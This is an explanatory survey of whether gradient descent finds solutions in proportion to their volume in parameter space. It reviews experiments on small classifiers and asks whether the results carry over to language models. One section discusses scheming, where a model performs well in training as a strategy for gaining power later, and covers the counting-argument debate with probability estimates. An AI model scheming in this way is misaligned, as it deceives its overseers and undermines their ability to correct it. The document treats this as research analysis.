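# Whether basin-volume results from small image networks carry over to billion-parameter language models

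## What does it mean to say that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume?

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs match the training data. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples to estimate which change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

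Most modern networks have more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many weight settings reach a low loss. Some of these also do well on new data, while others fail badly. The volume hypothesis is one account of which kind training finds. It is that gradient descent finds each kind of solution about as often as guess and check would, where guess and check means drawing all the weights at random until the network fits the data. That procedure is too slow for all but tiny networks, but it would find each kind of solution in proportion to its volume, the share of possible weight settings that produce it. Researchers have tested the hypothesis mainly on small classifiers, and it is much less clear whether it holds for language models with billions of weights.

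### Weights, functions and volume

Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. Measuring a share of this space requires a prior, the distribution from which weights are drawn before the network has seen any data. This is usually the distribution that sets the starting weights. A region's volume is its probability under the prior. Ordinary geometric volume is a poor substitute. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that some regions where the network behaves almost identically have infinite geometric volume, because a weight that never affects the output can take any value.

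Many points in parameter space compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every output unchanged. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, measured how unevenly parameter space is divided among functions, using a network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. In ten billion random weight settings, some functions came up repeatedly, whereas equal shares would almost certainly have produced no repeats. A curve fitted to the frequencies gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89 and implies that the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can show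 only about ten orders directly.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate this to a general upper bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where P(f) is the volume of function f, K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the bound on a function's volume by a constant factor. An upper bound alone does not prove that any given network has this simplicity bias, so the evidence for the bias comes from the sampling.

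Data enter through the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each weight setting fits the training set. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use the simplest case, in which a function either classifies every training example correctly or is out. The posterior probability of a surviving function f, given training set S, is then

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

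where P(S) is the combined volume of all functions that fit. Suppose only two functions fit the data, one with 3% of parameter space and the other with 1%. Guess and check ends at the larger one three times out of four. Mingard and colleagues compare P_B with P_OPT(f|S), the probability that an optimizer started from random weights ends at f. In their terms, the volume hypothesis is that the two are about equal.

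### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model multiplies its input by u + v, and the right answer is always zero. On an input of 1, its squared error is K(u,v) = (u+v)². Every point on the line u = −v is a perfect solution, because an opposite change in v cancels any change in u. If we tolerate a small error, K < ε, then u + v can lie anywhere between −√ε and √ε, which gives a strip along the line. If the prior spreads u and v evenly over the square from −1 to 1, the strip has area 4√ε − ε out of a total of 4. For small ε the second term is negligible, so the area is roughly proportional to ε^(1/2).

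In a different model, u and v might each have to be right, with K = u² + v². Only one point is perfect, and the set K < ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε. At ε = 0.01, the strip fills 9.75% of the square and the disc fills 0.79%. Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.0001, shrinks the strip by a factor of about ten, to about 1% of the square, and the disc by a factor of a hundred, to about 0.008%.

As ε goes to zero, the volume of weights within ε of the best loss shrinks like ε^λ, in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use the same strip as an illustration in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, and interpret λ as a count of the directions that the data pin down. A direction adds 1/2 if the loss rises quadratically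 along it, 1/4 if the loss rises only as a fourth power, and nothing if the direction is free. A model with d weights therefore has λ = d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction.

λ is not itself a volume, and the two can disagree at any tolerance one could use in practice. Let K = u² + v²/10⁸. The data pin down both weights, so λ = 1. But within the square the second term never exceeds 10⁻⁸, so at ε = 0.0001 the low-loss set is again a strip with 1% of the area, and the exponent of 1 shows only once ε falls below 10⁻⁸. Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume directly partly because they want its value over the whole range of tolerances.

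### Three claims under one name

The strongest version of the claim is that training samples the posterior exactly. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed something close to this, that SGD samples the zero-error region nearly uniformly, to derive guarantees about performance on new data. Scherlis and Belrose think the claim is probably false for real networks. It does hold in principle for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise of a carefully chosen size to each gradient step, but only over unrealistically long runs. Ordinary SGD also has noise, from its random batches. According to Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, this noise would make SGD sample the posterior too if it were constant across parameter space and equal in every direction, conditions that real networks do not meet. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei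 (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that one can tune SGD with a constant step size so that its movement around an optimum approximates sampling from a posterior. Their result does not determine which optimum SGD reaches.

Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker claim more plausible, that training ends in each low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's volume, regardless of where in the region it settles. A low-loss region is a connected set of weight settings whose loss stays below some threshold. If a landscape contained both the strip and the disc, training at ε = 0.01 would end in the strip about twelve times as often as in the disc, even if it always settled at the same end of the strip. On this view, the network's design makes simple functions common, and the optimizer only has to lower the loss without distorting the proportions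 too much.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, mean something different, which they explicitly distinguish from Scherlis and Belrose's usage. They claim that among weight settings with zero training error, those that do well on new data occupy most of the volume. This claim describes the loss landscape and involves no optimizer, so it could be true even if training ignored volume. If it were false and training did find solutions in proportion to their volume, the network would generalize badly. Pakman and colleagues are wary of using the claim as a basic explanation, because whether a solution "generalizes well" depends on which new data it is tested on. They treat it as a consequence of simplicity bias.

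All of these claims concern the size of low-loss sets, which is easy to confuse with the size of a basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which an optimizer ends in a given region. For example, a loss landscape along a line from 0 to 10 might have two valleys. One has a floor 0.1 wide, and everything from 0 to 7 slopes down to it. The other has a floor 1 wide, but only the stretch from 7 to 10 slopes down to it. Gradient descent from a random start ends in the valley with the narrow floor 70% of the time. Guess and check, which accepts only points on a valley floor, ends in the one with the wide floor about 91% of the time.

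The hypothesis has content if "volume" means the volume of the low-loss region. If it meant the volume of the basin of attraction, under the distribution that sets the starting weights, training would find solutions in proportion to volume by definition. Mingard and colleagues describe P_OPT as a measure of this basin's size, so their comparison tests whether basins of attraction are large where low-loss regions are large. "Basin" alone often refers to the low-loss region, but Scherlis and Belrose use it for the whole area from which training leads into that region.

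### The dispute over counting arguments

In AI safety, the question matters for predicting scheming, which is when a model performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer and a model with the intended goals could get the same training score, so we cannot tell from the score which of them training will produce. That depends on how training selects among equally good solutions. People have used arguments about the number or volume of solutions both to predict schemers and to dismiss concerns about them.

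In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) compared how many models there are of different types. A model that wants exactly what its developers want can have essentially one goal, whereas a model that pretends to share their goals to gain an advantage later can have almost any long-term goal. He took the results of Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the path of training has little effect on the final model, a view he leaned towards slightly.

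In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) set out a strict version of the counting argument but declined to rely on it. The strict version works only if SGD is equally likely to select any individual high-scoring model, and he saw no good reason to assume that. He argued that odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of schemers would disappear after 100 training steps if each step halved those odds, and a very large run may have more than a million steps. He also noted that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy version, which says that because many different goals would lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a strong reason against it. He put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its own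 situation and was produced by standard training.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered the counting argument with a parody. Suppose a network is trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Nearly every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so the counting argument implies that the network will memorize its examples and learn nothing about addition. Yet such networks do generalize. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

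A commenter on the essay objected that the parody counts functions when it should count weight settings. Far more weight settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so the prediction of overfitting no longer follows once weight settings are counted. The objection to the parody is sound, and the seven-input network shows the effect. But the objection also applies to Hubinger's tally, because a list of possible goals doesn't measure volume either. To measure it, someone would have to estimate how much of parameter space schemers occupy.

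The dispute over counting arguments continued in 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compared it to Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4 depending on whether one picks the chord by its endpoints, by a point along a radius, or by its midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning until one specifies the procedure. The volume hypothesis specifies drawing weights from the starting distribution and keeping those that fit the training data. So Belrose could reject counting arguments in 2024 and defend a volume hypothesis in 2025 without contradiction. If language-model training matches that procedure, the likelihood of scheming depends on volumes, which are measurable at least in principle. If it does not, the order in which training builds up a model's abilities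 and goals may matter a good deal. Carlsmith guesses that the order does matter, and he thinks scheming is more likely if so.

### How the tested networks differ from language models

Developers train the language models in this dispute on a huge body of text and then fine-tune them, often with human feedback. Most of the evidence about volume comes from very different systems. Mingard and colleagues trained small networks many thousands of times to sort inputs, mostly images, into two classes. Pakman and colleagues studied networks in which every weight was either +1 or −1.

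| | Small experiments | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Mostly small images; 30 to 600 training examples in Pakman and colleagues | Billions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Passes over the data | As many as it takes to fit every example | Mostly one during pretraining |
| Optimizer | SGD, Adam and similar methods; random sampling for comparison | Mainly adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step using past gradients |
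| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights for pretraining, pretrained weights for fine-tuning |
| Stopping point | Every training example classified correctly | A set budget of data or computation, with the loss well above zero |
| Number of weights | About 76,000 to 152,000 in Pakman and colleagues | Billions or more |

The difference in optimizers is smaller than it may look, because Mingard and colleagues tested Adam and three other variants as well as plain SGD. The stopping point is a bigger problem. A small classifier fits the data when it labels every training example correctly, and the posterior is the prior restricted to the weight settings that do this. No language model predicts every next word correctly, so researchers have to choose a loss threshold to define a region's volume, and their choice affects the prediction. In the two-parameter example, the strip is about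 12 times the size of the disc at ε = 0.01 and about 127 times at ε = 0.0001.

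## What did the first small-network experiments find?

Small classifiers avoid the problem of choosing a loss threshold. They also take little enough compute to train a million times, so researchers can count how often training ends at each solution. Several groups have compared those counts with the counts expected from random sampling, or have tried to measure volumes directly.

Valle Pérez and colleagues made one of the first comparisons between training and random sampling, using their network with seven yes/no inputs. They trained it many times and counted how often it ended at each function that fit the training data, then estimated how often random sampling would produce each one. The two sets of frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. Plain SGD did not reach zero error on this task, so they used Adam and another variant of SGD. They called the evidence promising but said the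 question needed much more work.

### Counting solutions by their test labels

Mingard and colleagues did much of that work, on larger networks and real data. An image classifier gives a label to every possible image, so nobody can write down its whole function. The researchers instead identified each function by the labels it gives to a small test set. Two networks count as the same function if they agree on the test set, even if they differ on other images. With 100 test images and two classes, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and about 10³⁰ such strings are compatible with a perfect score on the training set.

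Their main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or about 1.9 million weights, to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each run, they drew random starting weights, trained on 10,000 images, and stopped after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) that ended with perfect training accuracy. They then recorded the network's labels on the 100 test images. After a million runs, they used the share of runs that ended at a function f as their estimate of P_OPT(f|S) with SGD as the optimizer. They left out any run that failed to reach perfect accuracy.

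This counting works only because the test set is small. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the million runs, so their frequencies are easy to estimate. Mingard and colleagues expect that doubling the test set would roughly square the number of runs needed, from a million to a trillion.

### Standing in for guess and check

The other half of the comparison, P_B(f|S), is the frequency with which guess and check would end at f. Nobody can run guess and check on 10,000 images. It takes 1/P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is again the total volume of the functions that fit. An error bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues computed gives an idea of the size of this number. With m training examples, the expected test error ε of guess and check satisfies

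−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and 10,000 MNIST images, they obtained a bound of 13.4%. The error after ordinary training was 2.3%. Working backwards from 13.4% gives a P(S) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰.

Mingard and colleagues therefore replaced the finite network with an infinitely wide one. As the layers of a randomly initialized network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances depend on the network's design and the inputs. The infinitely wide network is called a Gaussian process. With squared-error loss, its posterior has an exact formula, so one can draw outputs for the 100 test images given the training labels without sampling any weights. One then assigns positive outputs to one class and the rest to the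 other, and records the resulting string.

The approximation did well where it could be checked against real networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million random finite networks and recorded how each labelled ten MNIST images. The frequencies matched the Gaussian process extremely well, although ten images allow only 1,024 labellings. Mingard and colleagues returned to the seven-input network, where guess and check can be run directly. They fixed the labels of 32 of the 128 inputs, drew ten billion random weight settings, and kept those that reproduced these labels. The resulting functions appeared with frequencies of the same order of magnitude as under SGD. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, SGD made the most likely functions about twice as likely as guess and check did. This test doesn't assume infinite width, but it covers only a toy problem.

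The posterior has no exact formula under cross-entropy loss, so most of Mingard and colleagues' experiments with it needed a second approximation, called expectation propagation. On the seven-input network, this approximation sometimes badly underestimated probabilities, and for the most complex targets it never produced the same function twice. To correct for the underestimates, the researchers multiplied all the estimates for each system by a constant to make them sum to one. The constant was 3.59 for the MNIST network but about 115,000 for a network trained on text. This rescaling cannot create a correlation, but it is partly why the two sets of probabilities match in absolute size for cross-entropy, so the squared-error results are better evidence.

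Pakman and colleagues object to the whole method, arguing that infinite-width approximations do not directly apply to practical networks. The checks on small problems only partly address this objection, because they show that the approximation is good for ten images or 128 inputs, while the main experiments condition on 10,000 images.

### How close the agreement was

On the MNIST task with squared error, the functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average function that fits the training set has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so both methods concentrated on the same tiny group of functions. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

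Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with other data and networks. For one dataset, a set of film reviews from IMDb, they used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The table gives their squared-error results.

| Task | Network and optimizer | Training / test examples | Share of optimizer runs at functions found by both methods | Share of Gaussian process draws at those functions |
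|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd digit | Two hidden layers, SGD | 10,000 / 100 | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two groups of clothing | Convolutional, SGD | 10,000 / 100 | Over 99%, at a single function | Over 99%, at the same function |
| IMDb, positive or negative review | LSTM, Adadelta | 45,000 / 50 | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, 34 measurements | Three hidden layers, Adam | 301 / 50 | 99.8% | 43.1% |
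| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomized | Two hidden layers, SGD | 10,000 / 50 | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The text result is weaker than the image results, but it rests on only 2,200 training runs, and small samples miss functions that would appear in larger ones. The task was also very different from language modelling. The network answered one yes/no question per review, and Mingard and colleagues had removed the most common words so that some functions would appear often enough to count.

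The agreement on MNIST is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole string is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. A few ambiguous images had by far the highest error rates, and these rates were similar for SGD and the Gaussian process. Two methods that tend to fail on the same few images at similar rates will also give similar probabilities to most of the functions that either one produces. The agreement is still evidence for the volume hypothesis, but it amounts to a match on a handful of error rates.

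A factor of ten is also small only on the scale of these experiments. If two kinds of model each took up about half of the volume, and the optimizer made one ten times as likely as the other, that difference would matter a great deal to someone trying to predict which kind training will produce.

### Where the optimizer made a difference

Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the "first order determinant" of what SGD finds, but report several smaller effects that it does not explain. They trained the MNIST network with four adaptive optimizers, using cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images. The average test error was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. The volumes are the same for all four optimizers, so they cannot explain the differences in error.

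Batch size also affected test error. With Adam, the error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and a fourfold increase in the learning rate (the size of each step) reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches instead gave lower test error. Training for 64 more epochs after the first perfect score reduced Adam's error to 1.73% and, on average, moved the frequencies closer to the posterior.

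These differences are a percentage point or two, whereas a function picked at random from all that fit the training set would get about half of the test images wrong. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior explains why networks generalize at all, and that the choice of optimizer and its settings explains some of the remaining variation.

Two other experiments produced larger gaps between the optimizer and the Gaussian process. With a training set of 1,000 images, only about 40% of Adagrad's runs ended on functions that the Gaussian process also found. The agreement improved as the training set grew. When a fifth of the training labels were randomized, SGD still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of its runs ended on functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process sample. SGD's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian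 process.

The label experiment fits Mingard and colleagues' explanation of why SGD agrees with the posterior elsewhere. They have no proof that SGD should follow the posterior, and they say that one would not expect this of an arbitrary learning system. They argue that when the volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the basins of attraction will probably differ in the same direction, because other influences on the optimizer are small by comparison. Only more complicated functions can fit random labels, and volume is spread more evenly among those functions, so the other influences can matter more.

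They also draw an analogy with evolution. Simulations of evolving RNA molecules tend to reach shapes in proportion to how many genetic sequences produce them, because common shapes turn up first, long before the process could reach equilibrium. Networks that stop training at the first perfect score may behave similarly, without SGLD's very long runs.

The neural tangent kernel, an idealized model of gradient descent that assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, predicted SGD's behaviour less well than random sampling did. The functions it produced covered only 65.8% of SGD's runs on MNIST. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the step size explained the shortfall but had not confirmed it.

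### Why simple functions take up so much volume

If training follows the prior, we still need to explain why the prior favours functions that generalize. This line of work attributes it to simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues had seen this bias in the seven-input network. To look for it in a larger one, they sampled 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each one labelled 1,000 colour photographs. They measured the complexity of each labelling by the share of images whose label would flip after a small change to the image. Labellings with higher estimated probability were less complex.

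This kind of evidence is only a correlation: networks have a simplicity bias and they generalize, but some other property could be responsible for the generalization. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the bias and measured the effect on generalization. They used networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. As the spread of the random weights increases, these networks enter what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the simplicity bias weakens. Networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, show almost no such effect.

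The researchers trained a ten-layer tanh network with seven yes/no inputs to zero error on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64. With a weight spread of 1, the network generalized well when the target function was simple. With a spread of 8, it did much worse on simple targets and usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

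The network with the larger spread was still strongly biased toward simple functions. Its simplest functions were each about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that they were still more likely in total. The number of functions with complexity K, measured in bits, grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. This is close to what the researchers measured at a spread of 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.2K), and functions with 100 extra bits of complexity are together about a million times as likely as the simpler ones. A random draw then almost always gives a complex function, and SGD did not overcome this.

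Data shift the balance back towards the target. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of getting m random training examples right. Averaged over training sets, its posterior probability is therefore roughly proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε)^m.

For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. If it is ten bits simpler than the target and probability falls as 2^(−K), its prior probability is 1,024 times the target's, so it is still slightly more likely than the target after 64 examples. With 128 examples, it is far less likely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used a version of this formula, with functions grouped by complexity, to predict how complex the trained networks would be. The predictions followed the main trends in 1,000 SGD runs for several targets and training-set sizes, in both regimes.

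This is better evidence than a correlation, but the weight spread sets both the prior and the starting point of training, so large starting weights could in principle harm generalization in ways unrelated to volume. The successful predictions count against that, because they use only the prior and the data.

The same group found a similar pattern in image networks. Tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, did worse as the spread of their weights and the number of layers increased. Random MNIST networks with a larger spread also produced more complex labellings. These systems were too big for the full calculation, so the argument here rests on their resemblance to the small case. Mingard, Rees and colleagues do not extend it to language models. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes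 from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias present at initialization.

### Searching without gradients

All the experiments on real images so far compared a real optimizer with a mathematical stand-in for random sampling. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran actual guess and check, drawing the weights uniformly at random. They also trained networks with other methods that use no gradients. If good generalization came from gradient descent, these networks should have done clearly worse on new data.

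Chiang and colleagues found that networks trained on few examples with gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They concluded that the shape of the loss landscape can explain generalization without any special bias from gradient descent.

Guess and check is the more informative of these methods because its chance of finding a type of solution is proportional to that type's volume. A search that starts from one weight setting and keeps whatever changes lower the loss has its own basins of attraction, as gradient descent does. Its success therefore shows that generalization does not need gradients, but does not establish whether volume decides the outcome.

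Guess and check is practical only for very small problems because it requires so many random draws. If random networks produced every labelling equally often, fitting 32 examples from two classes would take about 4.3 billion draws on average, and fitting 32 examples from ten classes would take 10³². Simplicity bias reduces these numbers when the correct labelling is simple, but they still grow quickly with each added example or class. Pakman and colleagues say that extending the method to larger training sets or to many classes is unfeasible.

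Similar accuracy is also a looser standard than the one Mingard and colleagues used, since two methods can make the same number of errors and still produce different functions. Peleg and Hein (2024) dispute the result itself, arguing that it disappears with proper initialization and loss normalization.

### Measuring the volume of bad solutions

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained the image network VGG13 with eleven gradient-based methods and two without gradients. The results differed somewhat, but every method generalized far better than a linear model. Like Chiang and colleagues later, they took this as a sign that the loss landscape mattered more than the optimizer. They then asked why training avoids solutions that fit the training data but fail on other data.

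The researchers produced such solutions by poisoning the data. They added examples with wrong labels to a normal training set and trained a network to fit all of it. The resulting network gets the original examples right, so it is a valid solution to the original problem, but it generalizes badly. They could then compare its volume with that of a normally trained network, measuring both using only the loss on the original examples.

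Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, describe how the measurement works. Starting from the trained weights, one picks a random direction in parameter space and moves along it until the loss crosses a threshold. The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. In a space of n dimensions, the volume is

V = V_ball × average of rⁿ over all directions,

where V_ball is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In practice one averages over a limited number of random directions. Huang and colleagues applied the method to a two-dimensional toy problem with points arranged in spirals and to photographs of house numbers. In both cases the poisoned solutions had significantly smaller volumes than the normal ones.

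The exponent n makes the estimate fragile. In a network with a million weights, a radius that is 1% longer contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average, so the longest sampled radius almost entirely determines the estimate. The method also misses any part of the region that a straight line from the trained weights cannot reach. Fan and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that the method can still rank solutions whose volumes differ by more than the errors.

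They repeated the poisoning test on 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 500 random directions per network and a loss threshold of 0.1. The poisoned networks again had smaller volumes, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs with very little poison. The difference was noticeable even when the wrongly labelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original training set. Scherlis and Belrose also repeated the test with a more modern image network, ConvNeXt, and an estimator designed to reduce these errors.

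The poisoning test measures the region around one trained network, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns the combined volume of all solutions of a kind. Bad solutions could each occupy a small region and still take up more of parameter space in total, if there were enough of them. The choice of bad solutions may also favour the expected result. A poisoned network has to fit the false labels as well as everything the normal one fits, and fitting extra examples, even correctly labelled ones, could shrink the region around it.

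## Does the agreement survive larger networks, more data and a different architecture?

Chiang and colleagues' finding that guess and check generalizes about as well as SGD no longer held when SGD's starting weights were changed. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that had perfect training accuracy. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. When they switched to Kaiming initialization, the usual method, which makes weights smaller in layers with more inputs, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's hardly changed.

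The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess and check. LeNet uses rectified linear units, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by ten multiplies the outputs by ten and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Guess and check depends only on those labels. SGD follows the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero once the outputs are large and correct. When SGD starts from large weights, it therefore stops almost as soon as it classifies the 16 training images correctly, and some of them are only just on the right side of the boundary between the classes. When it starts from smaller weights, it keeps moving the boundary further from the training images, which helps it classify new images.

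Chiang and colleagues had also compared networks at equal loss. Scaling up the weights of a network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing any predicted label, so they first divided each output by the product of the layers' weight norms. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, which is more closely related to the distance from the decision boundary. This choice reverses one of the conclusions, because at a fixed loss wider random networks do better under the first normalization and worse under the second. Peleg and Hein based their main results on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

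In another experiment, SGD started from 500 networks that guess and check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD still raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. At this scale, SGD moves away from the solutions that fill most of the volume and towards rarer ones that do better on test images. Volume still explains a good part of the result, since guess and check scores about 83% and a coin flip would score 50%. But guess and check makes more than four times as many errors as SGD.

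Mingard and colleagues saw no such gap with 10,000 images, where their Gaussian process made slightly fewer errors than SGD. They stopped training as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs. The longer training can't be the whole explanation, because Peleg and Hein's SGD did better than guess and check even after one epoch. The two groups also had different standards for fitting the data. With squared error, the Gaussian process had to match a target value for each training image, whereas guess and check accepts any output on the right side of the boundary, however close to it. The looser standard probably lets in many poor solutions. The amount of data and the size of the network are other possible reasons.

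### Wider and deeper networks

Guess and check is so slow that Peleg and Hein had to use only two classes and, in most experiments, at most 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. Within those limits, they widened LeNet in steps from 269 weights to 43,746. SGD's test accuracy rose, while the accuracy of guess and check and the share of random draws that fit the data stayed about the same. Extra width therefore seems to help SGD find better solutions without changing the mix of solutions.

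Adding layers, by contrast, made guess and check worse, while SGD got worse or stayed the same. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, because it appears even without an optimizer. They don't claim that depth is bad in general, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

Both patterns also appeared in a fully connected network and a small residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers. Peleg and Hein reached 128 training images on the easy task of telling 0 from 7, and the patterns held. Guess and check could finish with that many images only because of simplicity bias.

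Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied width and depth in a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* from n measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, but W* has low rank, which means that its rows are all combinations of a few basic rows. The "network" is a product of matrices,

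W = W_d σ(W_{d−1} σ(… σ(W₁))),

where the depth d is the number of factors, the width k is the size of the inner ones, and σ is a function applied to each entry. The training loss is the squared error on the measurements. The generalization loss is the squared error on the aspects of W* that the measurements do not touch. Guess and check stops once the training loss falls below a threshold ε_train.

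Their first theorem covers functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or no nonlinearity at all. As the width k goes to infinity,

P(L_gen < ε_gen | L_train < ε_train) − P(L_gen < ε_gen) → 0.

In a very wide network, fitting the data makes good generalization no more likely than it was without any data. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

For example, let W be a 2 × 2 matrix formed by multiplying a column of two random numbers by a row of two random numbers, which is a product with width 1. Then W₂₂ = W₁₂W₂₁/W₁₁, so three of the entries determine the fourth. With width k, each entry is a sum of k random products. When k is large, the four entries behave like independent Gaussian draws, so three of them contain no information about the fourth. Gradient descent does not have this problem. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that it recovers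 W* from small starting weights when d = 2, σ is the identity and the measurements are suitable. Alexander and colleagues say that their result is therefore the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

Their second theorem is about depth, and it favours guess and check. It assumes that the network is linear, that W* has rank one and norm one, that the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, and that the prior rescales the weights so that their product has norm one. The probability that the generalization loss of guess and check exceeds a constant multiple of ε_train is then at most of order 1/d, because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others and so is nearly rank one. In the 2 × 2 example, three entries again determine the fourth.

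Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Guess and check got worse as the width grew, until it did no better than a single random draw that ignored the data. As the depth grew to ten layers, its performance approached that of gradient descent. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with a nonlinearity that the first theorem doesn't cover.

The first theorem is consistent with the good results Mingard and colleagues got from infinitely wide networks. In the proof, each column of W is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs have nothing in common, so an infinitely wide network's outputs for them are unrelated. Two images of a seven, however, overlap, so even an infinitely wide network tends to give them similar outputs. Width hurts guess and check in the theorem because the useful structure there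 is low rank, which an infinitely wide network does not pick up. Whether text has structure of that kind is an open question.

Alexander and colleagues summarize the results by saying that the volume hypothesis fails when width is large compared with depth and holds in the opposite case. Large language models have thousands of units per layer and around a hundred layers, so they seem to fall in the wide case. But the two theorems contain unknown constants and use different priors, and neither covers networks whose width and depth grow together. The first theorem also keeps ε_train fixed as the width grows, so guess and check might still work with a stricter threshold.

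### Measuring volume at each level of test accuracy

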